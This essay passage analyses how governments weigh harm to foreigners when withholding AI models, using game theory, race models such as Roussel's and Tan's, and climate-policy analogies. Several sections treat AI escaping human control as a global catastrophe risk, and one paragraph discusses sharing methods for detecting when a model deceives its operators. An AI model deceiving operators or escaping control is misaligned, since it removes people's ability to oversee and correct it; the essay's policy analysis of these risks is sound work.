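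Grieco held that k is above zero even between allies, which would give every foreign country a negative weight. That is hard to believe of a government that depends on its allies' networks and bases. According to the Open University's *China and the USA*, many realists take the more moderate view that relative gains matter more when a state faces a powerful and antagonistic rival. In the formula, this means giving each country its own k and letting it be zero for some.

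Even for a rival, a negative weight can easily count the same advantage twice. If a weaker rival makes the country safer, that benefit should already be part of G. Adding 8 for the rival's loss would then repeat the mistake of subtracting global risk from a figure that already includes some of it. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Powell, Miller (2024) argues in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that how much a state cares about relative gains depends on its security situation, for instance on whether attack is easier than defence. Scholars should therefore explain this concern instead of assuming it. A government following this advice would work out how the rival's loss makes its own people safer and include the answer in G, instead of picking a k.

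Doing so would also expose a confusion between power and welfare. Realists worry about a rival state's capabilities. If criminals shut down hospitals in the rival country, its people suffer but its missiles work as well as before. Suppose that only 10 of the rival's 40 units of loss weaken the state and that the government gives the other 30 no weight. The rival's loss then adds 2 to the case for withholding, and the break-even weight on everyone else falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

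Scholars have also long disputed whether relative gains matter much in a world of many states. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that they obstruct cooperation between two states, but that the effect weakens considerably with more competitors. A calculation much cruder than his model illustrates this. If a state compares itself with the average of five rivals instead of with one, and k is still 0.25, the weight of −0.2 is spread over all five, which leaves −0.04 on each. A loss of 40 by one rival then adds 1.6 to the case for withholding, instead of 8. A state that refuses to cooperate with one rival may also fall behind the other four.

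Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal answered with a further proof meant to show that his result did not depend on those assumptions (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*). Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, later changed two of the premises by assuming that states compare percentage gains and that new states appear when old ones break up. Under those premises, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions as the number of states rises.

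Snidal's reply helps less with AI than with an issue like fishing rights. He accepted that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states are the central players, and the companies with the strongest models are mostly American or Chinese. His reply is more useful when considering the rest of the world. A government might have reason to worry about its one close competitor, but that hardly explains why it would want a hundred other countries to be worse off.

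### Limits and priorities

A government could promise never to add more than a fixed amount of global risk, instead of weighing harm to foreigners. It could then do whatever suits the country within that limit. Because H is 100 in the example, the government could withhold the model under a cap of 120 but not under a cap of 50.

A cap on another country's welfare can be rewritten as a negative weight on that welfare. Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, model trade sanctions as such a cap. The sanctioning country sets its tariffs to maximise its own welfare while keeping the target's welfare at or below the cap. In the standard solution to such problems, a number called a multiplier measures how tightly the cap binds. The sanctioning country then sets its tariffs as if it gave the target's welfare a negative weight equal in size to the multiplier. In their application to Russian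 oil, the sanctioning countries, acting alone, do best for themselves when Russia's welfare falls by 0.65 per cent, while an embargo would lower it by 1.45 per cent. Countries that push the loss beyond 0.65 per cent give up some of their own welfare to hurt Russia, which indifference to Russians would not explain.

A cap on global risk reverses the sign, because it limits harm to others instead of their welfare. If each month that a government holds a model back adds 10 units of worldwide harm, a cap of 50 lets it wait up to five months. If a sixth month would have brought the nation a net gain of 3, the government gives up 3 units to avoid 10 units of harm, as if it counted each unit of added harm as a loss of at least 0.3. If it had wanted to wait only four months, the cap would not have affected it, and the implied loss per unit of harm would be zero.

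A cap makes the weight on harm to foreigners jump for no good reason. Up to the limit, that harm counts for nothing, so the government could add 49 units of it for a trivial national gain. Beyond the limit, no gain is large enough. A cap on risk also leaves out B, the benefits that foreigners lose. And a cap on each separate decision does not stop small additions from piling up, the problem the OECD compares to a boiling frog. A cap of zero would remove the allowance, but the government could then never impose a restriction that added any harm, no matter what the country had at stake. Similarly, Anthoff and Tol note that a country with an absolute duty not to damage others through the climate would have to stop emitting altogether. A cap's one practical advantage over a weight is that nobody needs to estimate G, the number a government can most easily inflate.

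Strict priority for the nation is the other extreme. The government first picks the options that are best for its own country and considers foreigners only to break a tie, so the rule differs from ignoring them only when there is a tie. In the example, this happens at a home share of 0.3, where the nation gains nothing by withholding. A government with a w of 0 then has no reason to prefer either option, while one that follows strict priority releases the model and spares foreigners a loss of 90. But if G rises from 30 to 30.1, it withholds, imposing a loss of 90 to gain 0.1. Since nobody can estimate G that finely, real ties hardly ever occur, and foreigners would almost never affect the decision. By contrast, even with a w of only 0.001, a loss of more than 100 abroad outweighs a gain of 0.1 at home.

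A government could instead give strict priority only to vital interests such as survival. This rule is easier to accept, but the government would still need a weight for non-vital interests such as export earnings and bargaining power.

### Rich and poor foreigners

All the examples so far assume that gains and losses at home and abroad are in the same unit of welfare. In practice, officials often measure them in money, and a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists correct for this with equity weights. Anthoff and Tol assume that the value of an extra dollar to someone with consumption C is proportional to C^(−ε), where ε measures how quickly money loses its value as people get richer. From the deciding country's point of view, a dollar lost abroad then has an equity weight of

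(C_home / C_foreign)^ε

Suppose people at home consume $50,000 a year, people abroad consume $10,000, and ε is 1. A dollar lost abroad then reduces welfare five times as much as a dollar lost at home. If the 100 units that foreigners lose in the example are money, they correspond to 500 units of welfare at home values, and the break-even weight drops from 0.1 to 0.02. A government with a w of 0.05 would release the model if it applied this correction and withhold it otherwise.

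The correction also matters if officials put a monetary value on deaths. In Anthoff and Tol's climate model, the value of a life is 200 times annual income per head. If incomes match the consumption figures above, a death at home counts as $10 million and a death abroad as $2 million. Without an equity weight, the government would count foreign lives at a fifth of domestic ones before choosing w. With an equity weight of 5, both deaths count as $10 million.

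Anthoff and Tol object to the equity weights used by the British government and the European Commission, which compared each country with the world average, as a world government would. If the average is $20,000, a dollar of harm at home counts as 40 cents and a dollar of harm in the poor country as $2. The ratio between them is still five, but ministries measure a policy's other costs and benefits in ordinary domestic money, so the weights distort the total. In the example, G would stay at 30 while the harm at home shrank from 20 to 8, and the nation would appear to gain 22 instead of 10. The foreign loss would count as 200, and the break-even weight would be 0.11 instead of 0.02. To avoid this, a national government has to value harm at home at full domestic value and adjust only the harm abroad.

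Equity weights can't replace w, because they depend on how rich people are, not on their nationality. If foreigners are as rich as people at home, their equity weight is 1, however little the government cares about them. If they are poorer, it is above 1, whereas national partiality would put it below 1.

Negishi weights look more like partiality because they favour the rich. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to how much an extra dollar adds to their welfare. With ε at 1, someone who consumes five times as much as another person gets five times the weight but a fifth as much welfare from an extra dollar, so a dollar counts the same whoever loses it. Lang (2026), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, explains that climate economists adopted these weights partly to reproduce market outcomes and partly to stop their models from recommending large transfers from rich countries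 to poor ones. He compares the results to "one dollar, one vote", while equal weights on everyone's welfare give results closer to "one person, one vote".

For a rich country, Negishi weights work like national partiality. In the example, they count a foreigner's welfare at a fifth of a citizen's, as if w were 0.2. But a poor country that used them would favor rich foreigners, counting their welfare at five times that of its own people. Lang also reports the objection that models with Negishi weights are inconsistent, because they count an extra dollar as worth less to richer people when comparing generations but not when comparing regions. Officials who add up dollar gains and losses across countries, with a w of 1, look impartial but are using Negishi weights, possibly without knowing it.

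A government can account for both income and nationality if it first converts each foreign loss into welfare and then applies w, the weight it gives foreigners. If it merges the two steps, outsiders cannot tell what that weight is. Suppose a government counts a dollar lost in the poor country as 50 cents. It may have counted the dollar as $5 to correct for income and then given foreigners a weight of 0.1, or it may have skipped the correction and given them a weight of 0.5. A dollar lost by an equally rich ally would count as 10 cents in the first case and 50 cents in the second.

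## When does withholding serve the country that does it?

Withholding a model serves a country only if the country gains more than its own share of the added harm. This is most likely when its rivals have no substitute for the model, when it can use its lead before they catch up, and when little of the added harm falls on the country itself. Officials can check each of these conditions at least roughly.

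### Leads that run out

Withholding a model gives a country an advantage only over those who lack a substitute, so a government that withholds one "to stay ahead" should be able to say whom it is ahead of. Who must lack a substitute depends on what the country hopes to gain. For a military advantage, it is the rival. In the flaw-finding case, rivals already had an equal model, so the gains to the country's spies and diplomats depended on what other foreigners lacked. The spies lose their advantage when their targets' defenders get a comparable tool, and the diplomats lose theirs when allies can download one.

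It also needs time to use the lead. Suppose withholding adds 10 units of harm a month worldwide, a fifth of it at home. The country gains 5 units a month from its lead, but only after four months of preparation, because engineers first have to search the country's software and install repairs. After T months, the country's net gain is

5(T − 4) − 2T = 3T − 20

More generally, if the lead is worth b a month after k months of preparation, and the harm at home is c a month, withholding pays only if b is greater than c and the lead lasts longer than

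bk / (b − c)

In the example, the country breaks even with a lead of about 6.7 months. A ten-month lead produces the figures used earlier, a gain of 30 units against 20 units of harm at home. A seven-month lead leaves the country 1 unit ahead, and a six-month lead leaves it 2 units behind. If foreigners' other losses also build up month by month, shortening the lead from ten months to seven lowers the break-even weight on foreigners from 0.1 to about 0.014. If preparation takes six months instead of four, the lead has to last more than ten months for the country to gain anything.

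Real leads are about this short. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A rival that mainly lacks computers could also catch up faster than one would expect from its current models. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre built so far took about four months, while the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale would take twelve. He therefore recommends that any agreement to limit AI let members leave at four months' notice, so they can react if an outsider starts building.

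To establish how long a lead will last, officials would need evidence about theft, chips and construction, and tests of how well the best tools the other side can get perform the task that matters. They would also need records of how quickly organisations install repairs to establish the preparation time. Mosk's study of Project Glasswing, the best-documented head start, has no such records. A lead can also end without the government noticing, for instance if a rival steals the weights. The country in the example then loses 2 units for every further month it keeps the restriction.

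### Harm that comes back

The share of harm that falls on the country releasing a model depends on the kind of harm. Cyberattacks on foreign hospitals mostly hurt foreigners, though some of the damage spreads back through shared software and suppliers. Past attacks could help officials estimate how much. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI would endanger every country, and governments may underestimate how much of that harm would fall on their own.

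In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate the harm such threats pose to Americans alone. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of one at about 1.85 per cent over a decade. They propose a package of American measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

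With a world population below 9 billion, that reduction lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life saved, the US Department of Transportation's lowest value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume it all arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share, $517 billion, is still more than the cost.

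These inputs are deliberately cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost. The risk reduction is the weakest input. They defend 0.1 points as a low bar because it requires the package to prevent a catastrophe in only one in a thousand worlds like ours. On the cautious valuation, the package still breaks even at 0.062 points, so the result would hold even if the true reduction were more than a third below their figure, though the error could be larger than that.

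The package contains no restrictions on releasing AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Suppose withholding a model raised the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Americans would lose about $65 billion on the cautious valuation and $160 billion on the higher one. They are only about 4 per cent of the world's population, but their share of the loss would still exceed what the country could gain in trade or bargaining power from most restrictions. Even a completely selfish government therefore has good reason to reject a policy that adds noticeably to catastrophic risk.

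This narrows the gap between national and global interest without closing it. If every project on a list only reduces a threat that everyone shares equally, a national planner and a global one will rank the projects in the same order, because the country receives the same fraction of each benefit. But they will disagree about how far down the list to go. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a project that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The United States would gain only $646 billion, so the project isn't worth it for the country alone, but it is for a group of countries that share the bill. A government could also decide to pay for it alone out of concern for foreigners. The project would save about 5 million lives worldwide. If the same dollar value is used for every life, the government would need to give foreign lives only about a fiftieth of the weight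 it gives American ones.

The national and global rankings can also differ when an option brings the country a benefit other than safety. If the restriction that adds 0.01 points of risk also earned the United States $100 billion, the country would gain a net $35 billion on the cautious valuation, while foreigners would lose about $1.7 trillion. Withholding the model would then be rational only if the government gave foreigners less than about a fiftieth of the weight it gave its own citizens, which is again the break-even point.

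### Slowing development

Withholding a finished model is different from slowing the development of the next one. A government that withholds a model can let its companies keep improving it in-house and stay ahead, whereas one that slows development gives rivals time to catch up. Slowing development can still be in a country's interest if the next model is dangerous to the country that builds it.

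Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest alone could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant thinking. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If the AI escapes control, both get −C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe with an assumed probability of 15 per cent. Depending on the inputs, the two states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

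- **Safe Harmony:** catastrophe is so costly that both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other.
- **Subversion:** the leading state pauses, and the one behind races to overtake it.

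The appendix gives the thresholds between these worlds. If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))q − 1

where r is the risk of catastrophe from racing, σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Take two equal rivals (q = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1). At a risk of 15 per cent, C has to be at least 1.6, so a catastrophe must be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, with total defeat as the zero point. If the rival races, a similar formula puts the threshold at 8.9. Between the two values, the states are in the Trust world.

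A lead can make a moratorium harder to reach. With C at 2, equal rivals could settle on a mutual pause if they trusted each other. But if one of them has an 88 per cent chance of winning, it pauses whatever the other does, so the other races. If the assumed risk is 5 per cent, which Roussel and colleagues mention as a typical median forecast for human extinction, the threshold for equal rivals rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

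The payoffs also make pausing look attractive. If both states pause, one still wins and there is no risk of catastrophe. Such a pause is closer to a slow, safe race than to a ban, so the result does not directly apply to states that would have to give up superintelligence altogether. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, open letters and AI safety summits to show that concern about losing control is growing, but this evidence does not establish whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

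Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines what happens when one country slows down and its rival doesn't. The scenario runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, a stretch that takes the leader 18 months at full speed. The rival starts six months behind, races throughout, and learns about safety half as fast. Gan takes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe for the leader's own full-speed programme from a published scenario and treats it as the upper end of a range. With both countries racing, the global chance is 80 per cent. It then depends on what the leader does and on when the danger ends:

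| Leader's policy | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| **Full-speed race** | 80% | 99% |
| **Ceiling on monthly risk** | 97% | 99% |
| **Research only with older models** | 87% | 97% |
| **12-month pause, computers moved to safety research** | 29% | 94% |
| **12-month pause, computers moved to customers** | 71% | 96% |
| **Steady slow pace, with extra safety research** | 41% | 86% |

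Without a rival, the risk ceiling would lower the leader's own chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the older-models rule to 68 per cent. With a rival, both rules backfire in the middle column because they slow the leader mainly towards the end, when the models are most dangerous. The rival then almost catches up, and two countries have very dangerous systems at once. The rival's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the older-models rule.

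Every other kind of delay in the table lowers the risk, so delay itself is not the cause. A 12-month pause at the start leaves a 29 per cent chance of catastrophe if the leader spends it on safety research and 71 per cent if it gives the computing power to customers. How the leader uses the time therefore matters more here than the length of the pause. By the end of the pause the rival has also caught up completely, a disadvantage that these percentages leave out.

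The increases to 97 and 87 per cent depend on Gan's stipulation that the first country to finish also makes the other country's AI safe, for instance through a defensive intervention. In the right-hand column, where the rival's programme stays dangerous until it finishes, the ceiling does not change the risk and the older-models rule lowers it slightly. The results are a good reason to check how any domestic rule would work against a racing rival, but they do not show that slowing down at home generally makes the world less safe.

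The rival needs twelve months to close a six-month gap because it gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by copying the leader. As it comes closer to a leader that has stopped, it has less left to copy. If u is the ratio of copying to the rival's own research when the leader stops, and research speed is constant, catching up takes

(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

times as long as the original lead. When u is about 3.9, this is 2. Anything that reduces copying therefore buys time. In the full model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the speed of the rival's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Gan has better security for research secrets in mind, but restricting a release could have a similar effect if rivals would otherwise train their models on its answers.

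If both countries pause for 12 months and work on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 27 per cent, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. A longer pause lowers it further but is harder to keep. Computing power keeps growing, so a rival that cheats after two years needs only 5.7 months to catch up, even though the gap between the countries' models hasn't changed. The countries then have to pay for faster detection, and each will pay no more than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs, cooperation remains worthwhile until about month 19, or until about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

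### When a rival feels threatened

A country that keeps its lead may also provoke an attack. A rival might strike first if it believes that the lead will soon let the country destroy or dominate it. A government that denies foreigners a model while its own agencies use it could appear to be preparing to destroy or dominate its rivals, so any estimate of how withholding harms the country itself should include this risk.

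Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. By restraint they mean a limit on how a country uses its AI, so a country could withhold every model from foreigners and still show restraint. They defend the policy entirely by appeal to self-interest. A war with a country of similar strength would do extreme harm even to the winner, so the United States benefits if it can make one less likely by giving up an option it may never want to use.

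The promise is hard to make believable. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would also want to avoid being attacked before it could do so, so it would make the same promises and up-front sacrifices as a sincere one. It might even sacrifice more, because it has more to gain from the delay. Public promises work only if breaking them would hurt whoever made them, but voters may not punish a leader for betraying an adversary, and an overwhelmingly powerful country may not care about its reputation abroad. Its leaders or their aims may also change. Patell and Guest consider stronger measures, such as assets that the country would forfeit if it broke its word, or AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries' sovereignty. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. Checking compliance would also require openness about AI development, which conflicts with the secrecy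 that protects a lead.

A rival is easier to reassure if it is unsure how great the threat is. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that AI could give any country a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain that advantage, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. Together these imply a 6 per cent chance of destruction. If the rival would attack at anything above 5 per cent, the United States could prevent the attack by persuading it to lower the last estimate from 40 to 30 per cent, which brings the total to 4.5 per cent. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, that estimate would have to fall to 5 per cent. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is, so a government can't easily say how much this reassurance is worth.

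### Sharing the locks

A country can also protect itself by making its rival's technology safer. In Gan's scenario, when the danger lasts until both countries finish, the leader's 12-month pause leaves a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 47 per cent if the rival also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety.

The United States faced a similar choice with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) compares several such decisions. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about the locks, because a Soviet weapon fired by accident or by a rogue officer could have started a war that destroyed American cities. They shared only the general idea and left Soviet engineers to build their own version. But the United States refused to help China with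 such locks in the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, it helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons in other ways but again did not share the locks.

Ding attributes the difference largely to the technology's growing complexity. The early locks were simple enough that a general description was useful. Later ones were part of the weapon's inner workings, so sharing them would have required engineers from both countries to work together closely, and the Americans might have revealed how their own warheads were built. Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

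Sharing the basic idea of the locks gave away almost no military advantage and reduced a danger the United States could not have escaped. A government deciding which AI safety methods to share with a rival can apply the same test. It has a strong selfish reason to share a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its operators, as long as explaining it doesn't also help the rival build a more capable model. Some methods will fail this test, because training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also tends to make it more useful.

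## What happens when every government weights its own country first?

A government that keeps a model at home has to expect other governments to do the same. In the earlier example, withholding a model benefits a country by 10 and harms foreigners by 100. Suppose two countries, A and B, are both in this position, and each has a model that the other's defenders need. The table gives A's result first and then B's.

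| | B releases | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases** | 0, 0 | −100, 10 |
| **A withholds** | 10, −100 | −90, −90 |

A and B each end up 10 better off by withholding, whatever the other does. If each government gives the other's people a weight of w, withholding changes its objective by 10 − 100w, so both withhold whenever w is below 0.1. Each then gains 10 from its own restriction and loses 100 from the other's. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each government's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither had withheld.

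Mutual withholding is bad even by the governments' own standards. With a weight (w) of 0.05 on the other country, each government scores mutual withholding at −94.5 and mutual release at 0. With a weight of −0.2, mutual withholding still scores −72. Only a government that cared only about the gap between the two countries, a weight of −1, would see no loss. Adding countries doesn't help either. If there are eleven and each one's restriction lowers the payoff of each of the other ten by 10, they all end up at −90 again.

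The game depends on both countries having something the other wants, and most countries have no frontier model to withhold. Suppose A loses only 5 from B's restriction. If both withhold, A is 5 better off than if both release, while B is still 90 worse off. A then has no selfish reason to agree to mutual release unless B also offers it something worth more than 5, such as minerals or a military base. B would gain from any such deal in which it gave up less than 90.

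### Sharing on condition

Governments that deal with each other repeatedly have more options. Kotchen (2016), in *Which Social Cost of Carbon*, applies the standard theory of repeated games to climate policy, and the same reasoning works for AI models. Suppose A and B choose again every year, and both release until one of them withholds, after which both withhold for good. A country that breaks the arrangement gains 10 in the first year and loses 90 in every later year. If a unit of welfare next year is worth δ units today, breaking it doesn't pay as long as

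10 ≤ 90δ / (1 − δ)

This holds whenever δ is at least 0.1, so even two governments that give foreigners no weight can keep sharing unless they value next year at less than a tenth of this year. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. If each government expects the other to withhold every year, its own best choice is to withhold too.

The number δ also includes the chance that there will be a next round. A government that expects its next model to give it lasting dominance has little reason to protect a relationship it thinks is about to end. Slow detection also weakens the arrangement, though not by much in this example. If δ is 0.9 a month, a country that secretly withholds gains from it only if the other country takes more than 21 months to notice. Customers notice at once when they lose access, but they might take much longer to notice that a developer is serving them a slightly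 weaker version.

A government can also consider how the other side will respond to a single decision. B's release is worth 100 to A, and A loses 10 by releasing. So if A's release raises the chance that B releases by more than 10 percentage points, A should release even with a w of 0. Kotchen derives the equivalent result for carbon, where a selfish country that expects others to follow its lead will cut emissions as if it gave some weight to foreigners. An outsider who inferred the government's weight on foreigners from such a policy would overestimate it.

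### A morality that defeats itself

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that cases like this are a problem for ordinary morality as well as for selfish people. Ordinary morality gives different people different aims because it holds that we have special obligations to our own children, friends and compatriots. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, quotes Parfit's definition of a "directly collectively self-defeating" theory. If everyone successfully follows it, each person's aims under the theory are worse achieved than if nobody had followed it.

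*Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (Hammerton, 2020) restates Parfit's example of two parents who can each save either their own child from a lesser harm or the other's child from a greater one. Whatever the other parent does, each protects their own child best by saving it from the lesser harm. If both do so, both children suffer the greater harm. The game between A and B has the same structure, with two populations in place of the children and losses of 10 and 100 in place of the lesser and greater harms.

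Parfit proposed two revisions to ordinary morality that apply only when following it is self-defeating. The first says that everyone should ideally do what best achieves each person's aims. The second requires each person to do this if enough others will, so that those who cooperate do better than if nobody had. He did not conclude that parents should stop favouring their children.

In the game with eleven countries, if three release and eight withhold, each of the three loses 80, compared with 90 if everyone withholds. Three are therefore enough for cooperation to benefit the countries that cooperate. The eight lose only 60 each, so they are free-riding on the three. Parfit's revision would require the eight to release too, since enough countries are already cooperating.

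Parfit's argument condemns partiality only where cooperation is possible, so if B will withhold no matter what, A may withhold too under the revised morality. But a government that has never offered to share can't claim to know that its rival would have refused. The argument also doesn't help countries with nothing to trade. If only A has a model, withholding it harms B's people without setting back any of A's aims, so A's partiality isn't self-defeating. Anyone who objects to it has to show that B's people have a claim on A, which Parfit's argument was not meant to do.

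Hammerton cites four critics who think the revision is unnecessary because ordinary morality already contains rules or assumptions that prevent such cases, and notes that Parfit made a significant concession to some of them. If the critics are right, a government with special obligations to its citizens was never entitled to turn down a fair deal that would serve those citizens better, so the practical conclusion is much the same as Parfit's.

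### When the selfish choice is to deploy

The same conflict can push governments towards releasing too early. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the other state gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D, whichever of them deployed it. On average, the two states get

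first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second = SπV − (1 − π)D

A state faces the same catastrophe whether it goes first or second, so the catastrophe cancels out when the state compares the two. It prefers to go first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the catastrophe would be. A planner who adds up the results for both states would wait until V exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 500 and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. Competing states deploy once the prize is worth 12.5, while the planner waits until it is worth 262.5. A selfish state without a rival would wait until 137.5. Half the gap between the competitors and the planner comes from rivalry, and the other half from ignoring the other country's losses. Between 12.5 and 137.5, a competing state deploys despite expecting a net loss, and Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the catastrophe becomes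 twice as bad, the planner's threshold rises to 512.5 but the competitors' threshold stays at 12.5.

Tan's formulas imply that governments would not wait longer if they cared more about foreigners, though he doesn't consider this case. If each state gives the other's result a weight of w, the difference between going first and going second is multiplied by 1 − w, so it is still zero at the same value of V. The threshold therefore stays at 12.5 for any weight short of full impartiality. The catastrophe is just as likely whichever state deploys, so caring more about its victims doesn't affect the choice.

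This result depends on assuming that the rival will certainly deploy if the first state doesn't. If there is an even chance of that, and neither state gains or loses anything when nobody deploys, a selfish state's threshold rises from 12.5 to 75. If the state also gives the other country a weight of 0.5, the threshold rises to 137.5. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In that model, states choose before the race begins, when each can still decide to cooperate, whereas Tan's states are already racing and assume the other will accelerate. Which model is more accurate depends on whether governments still believe that a rival might wait.

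The race gets worse when a state believes its own safety work is better than its rival's. If it thinks its system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 78 per cent, its threshold for deploying falls from 12.5 to zero, so it would deploy a system that brought it no benefit just to stop the rival from going first. An impartial government with the same belief would also want to go first if it thought the rival was certain to deploy. If each side believes its own system is safer, at least one is wrong.

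Sharing the prize slows the race because a state loses less by coming second. With these numbers, the states would wait as long as the planner if the loser were guaranteed about 48 per cent of the prize. Tan also considers making a state post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. To match the planner's threshold, the collateral would have to be twice the loss one state would suffer in the catastrophe, and he accepts that no state could pay this.

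### The price of a ton of carbon

Governments have already had to decide how much to count harm abroad in climate policy. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The global version counts damage everywhere, and a country's domestic version counts only its own share. Kotchen uses a global value of $40 a ton, of which about $4.24 falls on the United States. An American government that gives foreigners a weight of w would therefore value a ton at

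4.24 + 35.76w

dollars. This comes to $7.82 if w is 0.1.

If each country acts alone and ignores harm to foreigners, it will apply only its domestic value, and the world will emit too much. Kotchen finds that if every country had to apply the same value, each would choose one above its domestic value, because a higher shared value also makes everyone else cut emissions. Suppose one of two countries suffers $10 of damage from each ton and the other suffers $30, and both cut emissions equally in response to a price. The first would want a shared value of $20 and the second would want $60. Both are twice the domestic value, because each country gets two tons of cuts for every ton it cuts itself.

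A completely selfish government can therefore still want a rule that makes every government, itself included, act as if foreigners mattered. In the symmetric game, A and B would both vote for a rule requiring them to give foreigners a weight above 0.1, because it would save each of them 90.

Agreeing on the exact value is harder. With a global value of $40, the shared values that countries and regions would choose range from $13 for Eurasia to $91 for India. In Kotchen's simulation, if everyone adopted the global value, emissions would fall by 22 per cent and the world as a whole would gain, but China, Eurasia and South Africa would be worse off unless others compensated them. Country A is in the same position when A loses only 5 from B's restriction.

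### One impartial government among selfish ones

A government that adopts the global value on its own may end up with a higher carbon price than it would in an ideal world. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* for the case where each additional ton does more harm the more the world has already emitted. Because other governments cut too little, emissions stay high and the next ton does more damage, so an impartial government sets a higher price.

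A small example also shows how other countries respond. Suppose another ton of emissions does $30 of damage to each of two equal countries if neither has cut emissions, and $1 less for every unit the two have cut in total. Each unit a country cuts costs it $1 more than the last, so a price of $10 leads to a cut of 10 units.

| | Price in country 1 | Price in country 2 | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
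| **Both selfish** | $10 | $10 | 20 |
| **Country 1 impartial, country 2 selfish** | $15 | $7.50 | 22.5 |
| **Both impartial** | $12 | $12 | 24 |

When country 1 becomes impartial, it cuts 5 more units and country 2 cuts 2.5 fewer, because the problem is less urgent for country 2. This offsets half of country 1's additional effort. Releasing models could have a similar effect. If one country supplies good defensive tools to everyone, another country's restriction does less harm abroad, and the government that imposed the restriction may feel freer to keep it.

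Schmidt and colleagues also tested whether governments behave this selfishly. If governments counted only domestic damage, their carbon prices should be proportional to population, because a larger country suffers more of the harm from its own emissions. The American price should then have been about 2.6 times Japan's and 33 times Sweden's. In 2020 the average prices were $0.73 in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67.40 in Sweden. Across 195 countries, population and price were not significantly related (p = 0.49), and controlling for income, expected climate damage and other differences did not change that.

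This is good evidence against the simple theory, but it doesn't show that governments are impartial. Most countries had no carbon price, and a government can also cut emissions through regulation or subsidies, which the data don't cover. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that lobbying, fear of losing industry to competitors and weak public support may explain low prices better than free-riding does.

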